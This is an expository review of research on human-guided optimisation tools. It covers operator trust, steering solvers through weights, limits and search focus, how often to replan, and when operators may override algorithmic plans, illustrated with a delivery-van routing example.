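Thomer built a human-guided algorithm in this way and had participants use it to plan routes for military aircraft attacking enemy targets. He expected operators to understand the solution process better, calibrate their trust more accurately and produce better solutions. In his abstract, he reports that trust-based design had a significant effect on trust, the performance of the human-guided algorithm and, in some cases, the quality of the final solutions.

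The abstract gives no sample size, measures or effect sizes, and does not specify whether trust became more accurate or merely stronger. Thomer also found that operators needed additional trust-related information about the tool, the solution process and the final solution before they could calibrate their trust properly. This probably means that even his own interface lacked information they needed, though he may mean only that they needed more than conventional interfaces provide.

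*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, and cites both the thesis and a 2007 conference paper that Thomer co-wrote. Only six people took part. They used different interfaces to plan missions for several uncrewed aircraft against targets with known values and risks. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds, and a whole planning session could last 15 minutes. Some interfaces let participants change the weights of five factors in the objective function: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

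By those two criteria, participants produced the best plans with an interface that did not let them change the objective function. But they gave the highest ratings to the interface with the most control over that function. They found adjusting the weights more intuitive and trusted the resulting solution more.

This may not be a case of misplaced trust, although it looks like one. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than value and time. For example, an operator might have to choose between a 100 km van plan that keeps drivers waiting for 40 minutes and a 108 km plan with 10 minutes of waiting. An operator who counts each minute of waiting as half a kilometre scores the plans at 120 and 113 and chooses the longer one. A researcher who measures only distance would record that steering made the result 8 per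 cent worse.

So the participants may have trusted the plans because the plans served their goals better, or because they had helped to make them. Six people are too few to settle much. A clearer experiment would ask participants to state their goals before planning, then score each plan on those goals as well as the official ones.

In Clare and colleagues' own experiment, operators directed several uncrewed vehicles in real time. Letting operators choose the planner's goals did not significantly change mission performance, but it improved their awareness of the situation, and they generally preferred it. Operators in both experiments liked having control over the goals, but neither experiment showed that this led to better plans by the official measures.

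### A planner for aircraft carrier decks

The Deck operations Course of Action Planner (DCAP) lets operators control both broad priorities and individual aircraft. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a tool for rescheduling aircraft, crew and vehicles on and around a carrier when something goes wrong. The operator decides when to ask for a new schedule, sets priorities for the planner, and then accepts or rejects the result.

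Several features of Ryan and colleagues' screen make constraints visible much as a display based on an abstraction hierarchy would, although they organised it around "local" and "global" views instead. Each aircraft has a timeline covering the next hour, and the four catapults and the landing strip have timelines too. The strip overlaps two of the catapults, so crews cannot launch from those two and land aircraft at the same time, and the display greys out whichever is unavailable. If an aircraft leaks fuel, a vertical red line marks the operator's deadline for a new schedule.

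The operator sets priorities by dragging four groups (aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) onto a five-level scale. Their ranking determines the weights in the objective function. The operator can also mark an aircraft as a priority and drag its timeline to suggest earlier or later tasks. The planner must respect fuel limits and task order, but it only tries to stay close to the operator's suggestions. The proposed schedule appears beneath the current one. A diamond made of four triangles shows how each group would fare, with small green triangles for improvements and large red ones for losses.

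Most of the claims for this interface rest on design argument. Ryan and colleagues chose a ranking because earlier research had found that people make relative judgements better than absolute ones, and based the diamond on research into displays that combine data in geometric shapes. They interviewed naval personnel and gave demonstrations, where the list of aircraft waiting to land was particularly well received. But limited access to naval personnel prevented a full usability study, and there is no evidence on whether the displays made anyone's trust more accurate.

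They did test the planner, comparing its schedules with ones based on experts' rules of thumb in 30 trials for each condition in each scenario. These trials tested the algorithm more than the interface. When a catapult failed during a launch, the experts' rules produced shorter missions and scored better on a measure of collision avoidance. When two returning aircraft developed faults, the planner's schedules were faster and slightly better at avoiding collisions.

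The planner did poorly in the launch scenario because it treated a brief closure as permanent. A crew member who walks into the safety zone around a catapult puts it out of action for a moment, but the planner left the catapult out of the new schedule. An operator looking at the proposed timeline could see that the catapult was idle but would probably have had to guess why. A list of the resources the planner had ruled out, with reasons, would have exposed the mistake. The van firm could do the same for the roads and vans that the solver treated as unavailable.

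### A cockpit for directing drones

Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, began with an abstraction hierarchy. They worked with fighter pilots on a cockpit display for directing several drones. An automated planner proposes missions, and the pilot supervises them, chooses between alternatives or adapts one.

The hierarchy describes the mission plan, with expected mission success at the top, followed by compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk. The third level splits compliance into tasking, timing and efficient use of resources, and risk by who or what is in danger. The two lowest levels cover functions such as flight and weapon performance, and physical elements such as the engines. The screen always shows the top three levels, and pilots can open the others when they have time. Icons stay grey when all is well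 and turn yellow or red as problems grow. When a new missile site puts an attack on an airfield at risk, for example, the planner offers two alternatives, and the pilot can compare their icons, routes and timings side by side.

User tests support the claim that pilots can spot problems quickly with these coloured icons. In earlier simulation studies, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states on similar displays and rated the displays as clear and well organised. Those displays, however, were for monitoring a system's state. The claim that the same icons will help a fighter pilot choose between two attack plans still rests on design reasoning, as Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the new interface with fighter pilots.

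Hiding the lower levels reduces clutter but makes the pilot depend on the planner to flag problems. At the van firm, the same design would show grey icons every Thursday morning, because the solver's formula treats the market street as open. An operator would be more likely to catch the error on a map. The cockpit keeps a large map in view, which lowers this risk for facts that have a location.

The figure for mission success also needs care. In one example, a plan has 60 per cent compliance, 80 per cent risk and 40 per cent expected success. Ernst and colleagues describe the success figure as the sum of the other two, but 40 equals the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If the software calculates it this way, the result is a score, not a probability. A pilot would then be wrong to expect four out of ten such missions to succeed, and no record of past missions could show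 whether the 40 per cent was accurate.

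## Choosing which parts of the search operators can steer

Designers need to choose how operators' changes reach the solver, as well as what operators may change. A van operator who wants drivers to wait less could adjust a weight in the objective function, drag a customer to another van and let the solver repair the rest of the plan, or pick the best of several finished plans. The solver has to do different work for each method, and the operator gets different evidence about how good the solver is.

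### Five kinds of control

Zhang, Pazour and colleagues borrow terms for interactive optimisation from a taxonomy Meignan and colleagues proposed in 2015. Meignan's review covers trial and error, re-optimisation, interactive multi-objective optimisation, interactive evolutionary search and human-guided search. A single tool can combine several of these approaches.

Trial and error requires the least of the solver, which only has to be fast enough. The operator changes an input, such as the number of vans, runs the solver, looks at the plan and tries again. But many heuristics make random choices, so two runs on identical data might return plans of 130 km and 124 km. An operator who adds a van between the runs may think it saved 6 km when the difference was only luck. Fixing the random choices does not solve this, because even a small change in the data can send the search down another path.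 The tool should run each version several times and show the range of results so that operators don't learn false patterns.

Re-optimisation means solving the problem again after a person changes the plan, while keeping that change. *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) mentions a scheduler for space-shuttle operations that works much like this. Users edit the schedule by hand, then run a repair algorithm to resolve any conflicts this causes. The solver has to accept fixed decisions, and ideally it leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. If the operator moves one bakery and forty other customers come back on different vans, nobody can see what the move did. A designer can discourage this by adding, say, 0.5 km to a plan's score for each customer who changes vans, so that rearranging forty customers is only worthwhile if it saves more than 20 km.

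By using the tool repeatedly, operators learn how much distance each request adds. When the van operator insisted on a particular driver for a loyal customer, the shortest plan grew from 100 km to 112 km, so the request added 12 km. The operator can infer this only if the solver found the shortest plan both times. If it had stopped at 118 km the second time, the operator would have thought the request added 18 km, when 6 km of that came from the solver's failure to find a shorter plan. Operators can also use this kind of edit to test the solver, which they can't do by overriding its final answer because the solver plays no part in the override.

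Interactive multi-objective optimisation suits people who care about several goals and cannot say in advance how much of one they would give up for another. The software shows a plan, the operator asks for less lateness in exchange for more distance, and the solver searches for a plan to match. Miettinen (1998), in *Interactive Methods*, points out that people do not need a complete set of preferences at the start because they learn about the problem and its possibilities as they go. Miettinen also assumes that they will have more confidence in the final solution because they took part throughout. This has the same weakness as the Mitsubishi survey's argument about trust, since taking part does not make a plan good. The solver also has to search equally well for every balance of goals. If it is good at finding short plans but poor at finding punctual ones, the operator will conclude that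 punctuality requires more extra distance than it does.

In interactive evolutionary search, the computer generates a batch of solutions and the person picks which ones it will use to breed the next batch. Scott and colleagues note that people have mainly applied this to design problems, where someone can recognise a good shape but cannot write a formula for it. The solver has to keep a varied stock of candidates and work with very few judgements. Judging eight plans a round for twenty rounds means judging 160 plans, which would exhaust most operators, while an automatic search can score millions.

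Operators who choose among candidate plans probably learn more about their own taste than about the solver. Zhang and colleagues classify interactive methods by how they capture and decode what a person knows. Decoding is the hard part here, because the algorithm receives the same click whether an operator picks the third plan for its tidy routes or because it keeps a van away from a school at three o'clock.

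### Guiding a simple search

Human-guided search lets the operator control where the solver searches and for how long. In Anderson and colleagues' routing system, the computer did the hill climbing and the person chose which region to search. Scott and colleagues explain how the system's controls worked. The screen always shows one complete plan. The operator can change it by hand, start a search for improvements, or go back to an earlier plan.

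The operator steers the search by giving each customer a high, medium or low mobility. The computer may move only high-mobility customers, and only onto routes that contain no low-mobility ones. A medium-mobility customer therefore stays on its route but does not prevent others from joining it. At the van firm, an operator who sees two vans crossing the same districts would set every customer on those vans to high and all other customers to low.

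Limiting the search to chosen districts helps because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of customers. A plan with 100 customers contains 161,700 groups of three, before counting the vans to which each customer could move. If the chosen districts have 20 customers, there are only 1,140 such groups, about 142 times fewer. The computer can therefore try moving two or three customers at once within those districts in the time it would take to try simple moves across the whole town.

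While the search runs, the screen shows how much the best move so far would save. When the operator stops the search, the software makes that move and updates the plan. The operator can then start a new search somewhere else, or repeat the old one with different limits.

When the search is stuck in a local optimum, the operator can move customers between routes by hand. If the firm's two vans each have five customers on the wrong side of town, dragging the first customer to the other van might raise the total distance from 130 km to 133 km. The software re-optimises both routes after each move, and the total falls to 100 km once all ten customers have changed vans. If the idea turns out to be bad, the operator goes back to the 130 km plan and has lost a few minutes.

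This kind of control needs a solver that can start from any plan, respect limits on what it may move, and return a usable plan whenever it is stopped. The operator can then see where the search gets stuck and how soon it stops finding improvements, which is process information in Lee and See's sense. But if a search of the eastern districts finds no improvement, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because it rules out only the moves the computer tried there.

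### Which jobs people did well

Scott and colleagues report that guided search outperformed an equal amount of unguided search in experiments with Anderson and colleagues' system. That result does not show which of the person's jobs improved the search, so they tested three of the jobs separately. They recruited three software professionals and computer-science graduate students, each with at least eight hours' experience of the system, and gave them benchmark problems with 100 customers.

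In the first task, focusing, each participant set the mobilities for ten plans, and the researchers compared two minutes of the resulting search with two minutes of search in which every customer could move. They had chosen the plans so that the unfocused search would improve exactly half. The focused searches improved 63 per cent, including about 27 per cent of the plans that the unfocused search could not improve. All three participants' searches were well ahead of the unfocused search for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one participant's were still ahead on average after two minutes. People could apparently pick districts where a short search would find improvements, but their limits also excluded improvements that a longer search would have found. Scott and colleagues suggest that a tool could start with the operator's focus and widen it over time.

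Next, participants tried to pick individual customers who could be part of a two- or three-customer move that improved the plan. Across ten plans, 109 of 1,000 customers qualified, so random picks would be right 10.9 per cent of the time. The participants were right 15.8, 19.1 and 9.2 per cent of the time, and they missed at least three-quarters of the customers who qualified. They hated the task, and one asked how anyone could determine the best customer to move when "that's what the computer is good at". The trouble was partly that the feedback marked the right customers without showing where they should go.

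The last job was deciding when to stop an unfocused search. Participants watched the progress report and stopped the search when they thought the worthwhile gains were over. On average they stopped after 57 to 59 seconds, with 74 to 81 per cent of the improvement that the full two minutes would have brought. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have achieved 68 per cent, and a fixed limit would have needed to be 90 seconds to achieve 80 per cent.

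So people were better at managing the computer's time than at doing its combinatorial work, though with three participants this is weak evidence at most. An operator who is good at deciding when to stop can also misjudge how good the solution is. A flat progress report is a good reason to stop the current search, but the hill climber's report is also flat at 130 km, where an improvement of 30 km is still possible.

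Scott and colleagues then trained two novices for two hours and gave them about 40 focusing trials over two days, with clearer feedback. The novices' focused searches improved 68 per cent of the plans, against 56 per cent for unfocused search. Scored against the best improvement that any search found for each plan, focused search averaged 0.52 and unfocused search 0.40. The novices often did well on different plans. On 58 per cent of the plans, one novice's score was at least 0.5 higher than the other's. The experienced participants had also disagreed. All three gave the same mobility to 86 per cent of the customers on one plan, but to none of the customers on another. Running searches from two operators on the same plan might therefore work better than relying on one operator, if the firm can spare the people. Focusing is also tiring, and one novice's results fell towards the end of each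 day.

Scott and colleagues caution that outperforming an unfocused search does not mean outperforming automatic search in general, since a computer might learn to set the mobilities itself. Many current routing heuristics do something similar. They repeatedly remove a group of neighbouring customers from the plan and reinsert them in better places, which amounts to choosing a region and searching it, far faster than a person could. On standard problems there is now little reason to let operators pick regions, unless they know something missing from the data, such as a driver's remark that two rounds keep meeting at the same junction.

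### Changing what counts as a good plan

Operators can also steer by changing the objective function. As long as the van firm's formula forbids late visits, nobody can trade them against distance. The firm could instead allow them and charge for each one:

score = distance in km + *w* × number of late visits

The weight *w* is the extra driving, in kilometres, that the operator would accept to avoid one late visit. The solver minimises a score, which is the plan's length in kilometres plus *w* for each late visit. For example, plan A is 100 km long with three late visits, and plan B is 120 km long with none. Plan A scores 100 + 3*w* and plan B scores 120, so the solver chooses B when *w* is above about 6.7. Raising *w* from 5 to 10 raises plan A's score from 115 to 130 and switches the solver's choice from A to B.

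Moving a slider from 1 to 6 may change nothing, and the operator may decide that it is broken, when moving it to 7 would replace the whole plan. Marking the point where the plan changes would make this less confusing.

A less obvious limitation of weights is that they can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose there is also a plan C, 115 km long with one late visit, which many operators would consider a sensible compromise. It scores 115 + *w*, so it beats plan B only if *w* is below 5 and plan A only if *w* is above 7.5. No weight satisfies both conditions. An operator who tries every position of the slider will conclude that the solver cannot find a compromise, and will trust it less than is warranted. If the operator instead allows at most one late visit and asks for the shortest plan, the solver returns plan C. A tool that offers weights should probably offer limits as well.

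Clare and colleagues tested how much freedom operators should have over a planner's goals. Thirty people each directed four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, through two 20-minute missions to find, track and destroy targets. Ten worked with a fixed objective function. Ten could choose one goal at a time from a list of five: covering the area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. The last ten could choose any combination. Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission. In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes.

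The groups performed similarly overall, but the operators who could choose only one goal found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. They also changed the objective 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for those who could combine goals. The only three people who destroyed a hostile target against orders were in the single-goal group. Clare and colleagues think that so much interaction raised the chance of error, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

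The extra control did not make operators measurably busier. Those who could combine goals answered messages faster than the fixed group at two points in the changing mission, which suggests that they had spare attention. In an earlier study that Clare and colleagues describe, operators ranked criteria to set a planner's weights. They performed no better than with a more manual method but needed significantly fewer steps.

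People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they performed no better on the mission measures and were no more satisfied with the planner's plans than the others. Some participants in every group complained about the planner, and one who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A designer would be wrong to take the confidence ratings as proof of better planning, although people who could combine goals may have been right to feel more confident, since they had a clearer picture of the situation.

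The comparison also has a flaw. The fixed function rewarded the planner for assigning high-priority tasks and keeping switching times short, so the groups differed in the formula as well as in their control over it. A cleaner experiment would pair each operator who sets the goals with another who receives the same settings at the same moments but cannot change them, so that any difference in confidence would come from having control.

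### How often to ask for a new plan

Conditions change while the vans are out, and a fast solver can produce a new plan every few seconds, but an operator needs time to judge each one. If that takes 15 seconds, reviewing a plan every 30 seconds takes up half the working day, and reviewing one every two minutes takes up an eighth.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied this with an earlier version of the same simulator, which prompted operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could also request one at any time. Rapid replanning raised workload and led to poorer performance, and operators who ignored the prompts and forced their own rapid replans worsened both. Poor performers tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft, while people with video-game experience worked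 with the prompts more and performed better.

"Following" a prompt here meant agreeing to look at the plan, not necessarily to use it. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, makes this clear in its account of what appears to be the same experiment. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently looked when prompted. These nine outperformed the other 22, and they changed about 30 per cent of the plans before using them.

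The researchers also had one person play a perfectly obedient operator, who answered every prompt, accepted every plan and added no search tasks. The nine found 20 to 50 per cent more targets than this person, depending on the prompting rate. They also covered up to 30 per cent more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more at 120 seconds. The researchers detected no improvement in tracking. The nine also did not destroy more hostile targets, a task that followed fixed rules once the operator had identified a target.

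These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of human guidance, because the researchers compared the planner alone with only their best participants. They also don't prove that looking when prompted improves performance, since people who were already good at the task may have had more time to answer the prompts. Still, the best operators took the planner's proposals seriously and rejected or altered a good share of them, which fits what a designer would hope to see from well-calibrated trust.

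If people dislike the pace of the prompts, the tool could let them set it. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 operators a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, with an option to turn prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially set to 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 62 per cent of the missions but tended to stay near its initial setting. Half of the missions that began at 30 seconds had an average setting of 30 seconds or less, while the median was 93 seconds for those that began at 120. Starting at 30 seconds led to the fewest targets found and the least time spent tracking them.

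With the dial, workload no longer differed between the starting rates, as it had in the 2010 experiment, but the dial did not improve performance overall. It is hard to explain why the starting setting affected how many targets operators found when it had no significant effect on how often, on average, they opened the planner. The frequent prompts may have done harm by interrupting people. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so the best pace may depend on which goal matters most.

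Van operators work in minutes where these operators worked in seconds, so the intervals will not transfer. The effect of the starting value probably will, so the designer should test the default pace. It also makes sense to prompt operators only when a new plan is worth the disruption. The simulator normally used a threshold for this. In one version, the button lit up when a new plan scored at least 10 per cent better than the current one, and a later version used 5 per cent. At the van firm, the tool should immediately show a plan that rescues six deliveries after a breakdown, but not one that saves 2 km and requires phone calls to three drivers.

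### Steering in ordinary language

Weights, limits and mobilities all require the operator to learn the tool's vocabulary. Clare and colleagues cite research by Hanson and others in which people planning routes for uncrewed aircraft thought more about their overall goals than about numerical optimisation. A language model placed in front of the solver can accept such goals in ordinary language. The operator types "keep everyone off Market Street until two on Thursdays", the model turns the sentence into a constraint, and the solver runs as before.

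The solver still checks every plan against the constraints it receives, so the language model cannot make it return a plan that breaks them. But the model can supply the wrong constraints, such as closing the street every day or keeping it closed until two in the morning. Even an optimality gap of zero would not reveal the mistake.

Vague instructions are harder still. "Keep Priya's round short" could refer to kilometres, hours or stops. "Try not to be late at the bakery" could become a strict time window or a lateness penalty of unspecified size. If the model sets the penalty at 5 km per late visit, the solver keeps plan A, which has three late visits. If it sets the penalty at 10 km, the solver switches to plan B, which is 20 km longer. The operator should at least see the penalty, since they did not choose it.

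The most direct check is to show the operator the constraint in a form with separate fields for the street, the days, the hours, the vans affected, and whether the rule is strict or can be broken at a penalty. The operator can then correct a wrong field without rephrasing the sentence. Ordinary code should fill in the form from the constraint the solver will use. If the language model writes the confirmation from the operator's sentence, it can paraphrase the request perfectly while the solver receives a different constraint.

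Many people will skim a form, so examples are a useful second check. For the market rule, the tool could list a van on Market Street at 1.45 pm on Thursday as forbidden, one at 2.15 pm on Thursday as allowed, and one at 1.45 pm on Wednesday as allowed. If the Wednesday van is marked as forbidden instead, the operator can see that the model has closed the street on the wrong days.

The tool can also apply the new rule to the current plan before solving again. If the operator knows that van 3 drives down Market Street at noon on Thursdays and the tool finds no conflict, the rule doesn't fully capture the instruction. Once the solver has run, comparing the new plan with the current one shows how much distance the instruction adds. An increase of 40 km for one closed street is a reason to recheck the constraint.

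Omissions need a separate check, because when the model drops an instruction there is no faulty constraint for the operator to notice. If an operator types four requests in one message, the screen should list all four beside the constraints that represent them, and show a blank beside any request that has no constraint. These checks are based on how the translation works, not on trials with operators, so a firm that adopts them should insert some wrong translations during practice sessions and count how many its operators catch.

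## Deciding when operators may override the solution

Steering changes what the solver searches for, or where it searches. An override comes after the search, when the operator replaces all or part of the finished plan and the vans follow the operator's version. The designer has to decide how much overriding to allow.

Suppose the van operator wants to move the bakery from van 2 to van 3. A tool that doesn't allow overrides would block the change. This protects a good plan from a bad edit, but it also sends a van into the Thursday market if the market isn't in the data. A tool that allows limited changes might accept any edit that adds no more than 3 km. This limits how much distance a mistake can add, but it can also block a sensible detour. Allowing any change suits firms whose operators often know things that aren't in the data or have to deal with breakdowns, but it offers no protection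 against a confident operator with a poor idea.

The designer can combine either kind of permission with a preview or a recorded reason. A preview shows the consequences before the operator confirms, for instance that the move adds 4 km and makes the florist's delivery ten minutes late. A recorded reason, such as "customer asked for a different driver", lets the firm check later whether the override was right. Researchers have tested limited and free changes directly, but the case for previews and recorded reasons rests mostly on design reasoning.

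### Why people give up on a better algorithm

One argument for allowing overrides, even if they don't improve plans, is that people may refuse to use a tool whose answers they cannot change. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the causes of this aversion.

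Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used the same eight facts about each applicant to forecast how well MBA students had done. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some saw the model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

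The model was more accurate than people in every study. But in all four studies that varied what people saw before choosing, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both the model's results and their own, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one study this difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

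Part of the drop may have been justified. Among people in that study who saw both sets of results, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which probably disappointed anyone expecting a precise tool. But their own forecasts were worse, off by about 27. A van operator who gives up on the solver after one poor plan could likewise end up with worse plans.

### Letting people change the answer

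In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can change its forecasts. In their first study, 288 people forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, having been told that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model. The figure was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

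The size of the permitted change seemed to matter little. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When people could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, 71 per cent chose it in each case, and 68 per cent did when the limit was 2.

A third study, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness persisted after feedback on errors. After a first round, participants learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. Those who chose limited changes had an average error of 17.90 percentiles, about the same as the unaltered model's 18.20. The average error was 20.25 for those who chose free changes and 24.50 for those who relied on themselves. These groups may have differed in skill, because people picked their own method. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered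 either limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes did better overall.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the basic comparison with 157 students who forecast share prices. When the algorithm's forecasts were fixed, 44 per cent of students used it. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to €5, on a price of about €100, 69 per cent did. The adjustments did not improve the forecasts, but students who were allowed to make them earned more on average because more of them used the algorithm.

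A third group could not change the forecasts directly but could choose, once, how heavily the algorithm weighted one of its four inputs, which resembles adjusting a weight in an objective function. In this group, 58 per cent chose the algorithm, which was not significantly more than 44 per cent. With about 52 people in each group, the difference between 58 per cent and the 69 per cent among those who could override forecasts could also be chance. These results therefore do not show that people accept an algorithm less readily when they can steer it than when they can override it.

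### Willingness and accurate judgement

These experiments show that control makes people more willing to use an algorithm, but this is not evidence that control helps them judge it. Suppose operators accept 60 per cent of a good solver's plans and 50 per cent of a poor solver's, and these figures rise to 80 and 70 after the firm adds an override button. Operators have become more willing to use both solvers but no better at telling them apart. If the figures had changed to 80 and 30, their judgement would have improved.

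*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that when people could adjust an algorithm's recommendations, they chose it more often and were more confident in their final forecasts, but their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. The 292 participants did the maths-test task and chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, having been told that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it freely. Participants were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

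This is nearly the opposite of what a designer would want, because an override is most valuable when the recommendation is badly wrong. The participants were mostly students with no special knowledge of the task, and they received no feedback. A van operator knows the town well but, like the participants, gets no feedback on whether a shorter plan exists.

Seeing a recommendation can also pull people towards it. In the first study of adjustable forecasts, people who saw the model's answer and could change it freely ended up about 8 percentiles from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. This improved accuracy because the model was better than they were. The same pull does harm when the algorithm is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect algorithmic support affected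 people's judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

There is slight evidence from one study that control improves people's opinion of an algorithm as well as their willingness to use it. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round rated it higher relative to themselves. Later, 30 per cent of them chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been unable to adjust it. Their higher opinion was more accurate, since the model outperformed them. But the study did not test a bad model, and control might equally make people think too well of one.

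### From forecasts to routes

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrated algorithm aversion with a driver who loses confidence in a GPS device after one bad detour, but none of their experiments involved planning a route. The finding about willingness probably applies to route planning too, because wanting a say in the result does not seem unique to forecasting. The findings about errors and limits are harder to apply.

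Operators can tell that a forecast was wrong once the true figure arrives, but a needlessly long route causes no visible failure. They may therefore tolerate a poor solver for years, yet lose trust in a good one after a single visible failure, such as a van blocked by a market stall.

Limits on edits also work differently for routes than for forecasts. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is small for any forecast. Moving one customer looks small on a map, but it might add 1 km or make six later deliveries late, so a routing tool should limit the consequences of an edit, not the number of customers moved. Compromise is less useful for routes too, because they can't be averaged. A forecast halfway between a person's and a model's can be more accurate than either because their errors partly cancel out.

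One advantage of routing over forecasting is that software can immediately calculate the length of a changed plan, which makes a preview possible. Nobody can score a changed forecast until the outcome is known.

### What overrides did at work

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied couriers' routes in a set of 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai. They did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated the fastest order of stops themselves. Their results therefore show how far couriers departed from a benchmark they may never have seen.

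The couriers chose the same next stop as the benchmark 47 per cent of the time. Agreement was 65 per cent with two parcels left and below 30 per cent with 14 or more. Couriers favoured nearby stops, even when going there first would lengthen the rest of the round. The median route's predicted time was 54 per cent longer than the benchmark's, and only 6.2 per cent of routes matched or beat the benchmark.

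The real loss is probably smaller. The benchmark is the order with the lowest predicted time, and searching for the lowest prediction tends to pick out trips whose times the model underestimates. No courier drove the benchmark routes, so their actual times are unknown. Couriers may also have had reasons for their order, such as knowing when an office would be open. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul doubt that better traffic information explains the deviations, because the routes couriers chose also took longer than predicted. Short breaks would also make routes take longer than predicted, though.

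Experience made little difference at the median, where predicted times exceeded the benchmark by 54 per cent for experienced couriers and 55 per cent for newer ones. The averages were further apart, at 83 and 125 per cent, and a small number of very bad routes seem to account for most of that gap. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul propose, but have not tested, showing couriers only two or three good next stops, which would rule out the worst choices and leave some freedom.

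Their review also covers a scheduling study by Ibanez and colleagues. Radiologists departed from the prescribed order of their tasks by doing quick ones first and grouping similar ones, which lowered their productivity.

Warehouse packers at the Alibaba Group departed from an algorithm's instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages, which increased packing time. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish departures by workers who have better information from those by workers who find the instructions too hard or too much trouble to follow. They still let workers override the algorithm, but changed it to predict when someone was likely to switch to a larger box and adjust the instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, the switching rate on targeted packages fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell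 by 4.5 per cent.

Evidence from shops is mixed. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or the environment was uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

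The best test of whether overrides improve results comes from pricing. At the fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can replace them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked overrides at random to measure what would have happened without them. Their first experiment covered only the half of overrides with the worst predicted difference in profit margin. Blocking these raised profit on the affected products by 237 per cent, although revenue fell by 60 per cent.

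In the second experiment, which covered the whole range, blocking every override cut revenue by 38 per cent on the products that managers had tried to reprice, but had no significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the overrides that looked better than the median did reduce profit. The managers followed fashion closely and could spot trends missing from the algorithm's data, but they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm set a separate one for each.

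### When overrides pay

At the van firm, suppose overrides save 10 km in 20 per cent of plans, add 5 km in 30 per cent and make no difference to the rest. The average saving per plan is

0.20 × 10 − 0.30 × 5 = 0.5 km.

The operators' overrides lengthen plans more often than they shorten them, but they still reduce the average distance because a good override saves twice as many kilometres as a bad one adds. Small changes would reverse this gain. If good overrides fell from 20 to 14 per cent of plans, overriding would add an average of 0.1 km per plan. It would add the same amount if the shares of good and bad overrides stayed the same but each bad override added 7 km.

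Rules for overrides can change the saving just as easily. The saving doubles to 1 km per plan if operators drop a third of their bad overrides after seeing a preview, but it disappears if a strict limit blocks that same third along with half of the good overrides.

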